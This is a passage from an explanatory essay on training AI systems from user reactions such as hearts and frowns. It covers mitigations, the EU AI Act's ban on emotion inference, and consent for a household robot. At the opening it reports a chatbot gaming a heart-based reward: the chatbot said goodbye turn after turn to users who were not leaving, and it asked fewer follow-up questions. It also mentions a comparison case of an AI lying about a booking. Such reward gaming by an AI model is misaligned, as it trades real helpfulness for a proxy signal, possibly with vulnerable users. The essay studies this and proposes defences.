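Users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and the most heavily trained version sometimes did so turn after turn to users who had not tried to leave. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The prediction model had not failed, since the number of hearts rose as intended, but a heart could mean "goodbye" as well as "this was useful".

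This gaming was much milder than lying about a booking. However, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be more vulnerable. Han and colleagues do not report whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently, so the most worrying result from the simulations remains untested on their users.

A developer who trains on reactions anyway can reduce the risk by judging the result with different evidence. If thumbs or smiles are the reward, the developer should use private ratings or later choices to decide whether the new version is better. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that score highly for helpfulness. This would prevent a large gain in hearts from making up for a loss of helpfulness, as it can in a simple weighted mix.

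### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

The law may also bar a developer from using a reaction model. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the systems are intended for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban by citing such systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and poor generalisation, as well as the imbalance of power at work and in education. Barrett and colleagues had raised the first three objections in 2019.

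The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) still lists the ban as in force, with limited exceptions.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the guidelines exclude from the ban systems that infer emotions from written text, systems that detect pain or fatigue, and call centres that track their customers' emotions by voice. The ban would therefore not cover a coding assistant that searches messages for swearing, but it would probably cover one that used an office worker's webcam to detect frustration.

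The laundry robot works in a home, so the ban would not normally stop it from reading its owner's face. If she employs a cleaner, though, her kitchen may count as the cleaner's workplace. Under Recital 18, detecting a frown counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. The law is less clear about a model that infers "she dislikes this route" directly from a frown, since dislike is close to an emotion.

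Systems outside the ban may still face other requirements. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition. The July amendment postponed the stricter duties for many high-risk systems, a category that includes emotion recognition, to 2 December 2027.

### Consent

Telling people that a system reads their faces does not amount to getting their consent. Cui and colleagues told the people who watched the taxi only that their reactions were being recorded for research, but obtained everyone's consent and debriefed them afterwards. A household robot's maker has less reason to be vague. It could ask the owner for separate permission to read her reactions, keep the recordings and use them for training, since she might not mind the robot asking a question when she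 frowns but not want the company to keep recordings of her face.

A user's consent does not cover her guests, so the robot should stop reading faces when someone who has not agreed comes in. If she refuses consent, the robot should still work and let her correct it by speaking or pressing a button. Knowing what the robot does with her reactions may lead her to exaggerate or hide them, so the robot would need to estimate its likelihood ratios again after she agrees.
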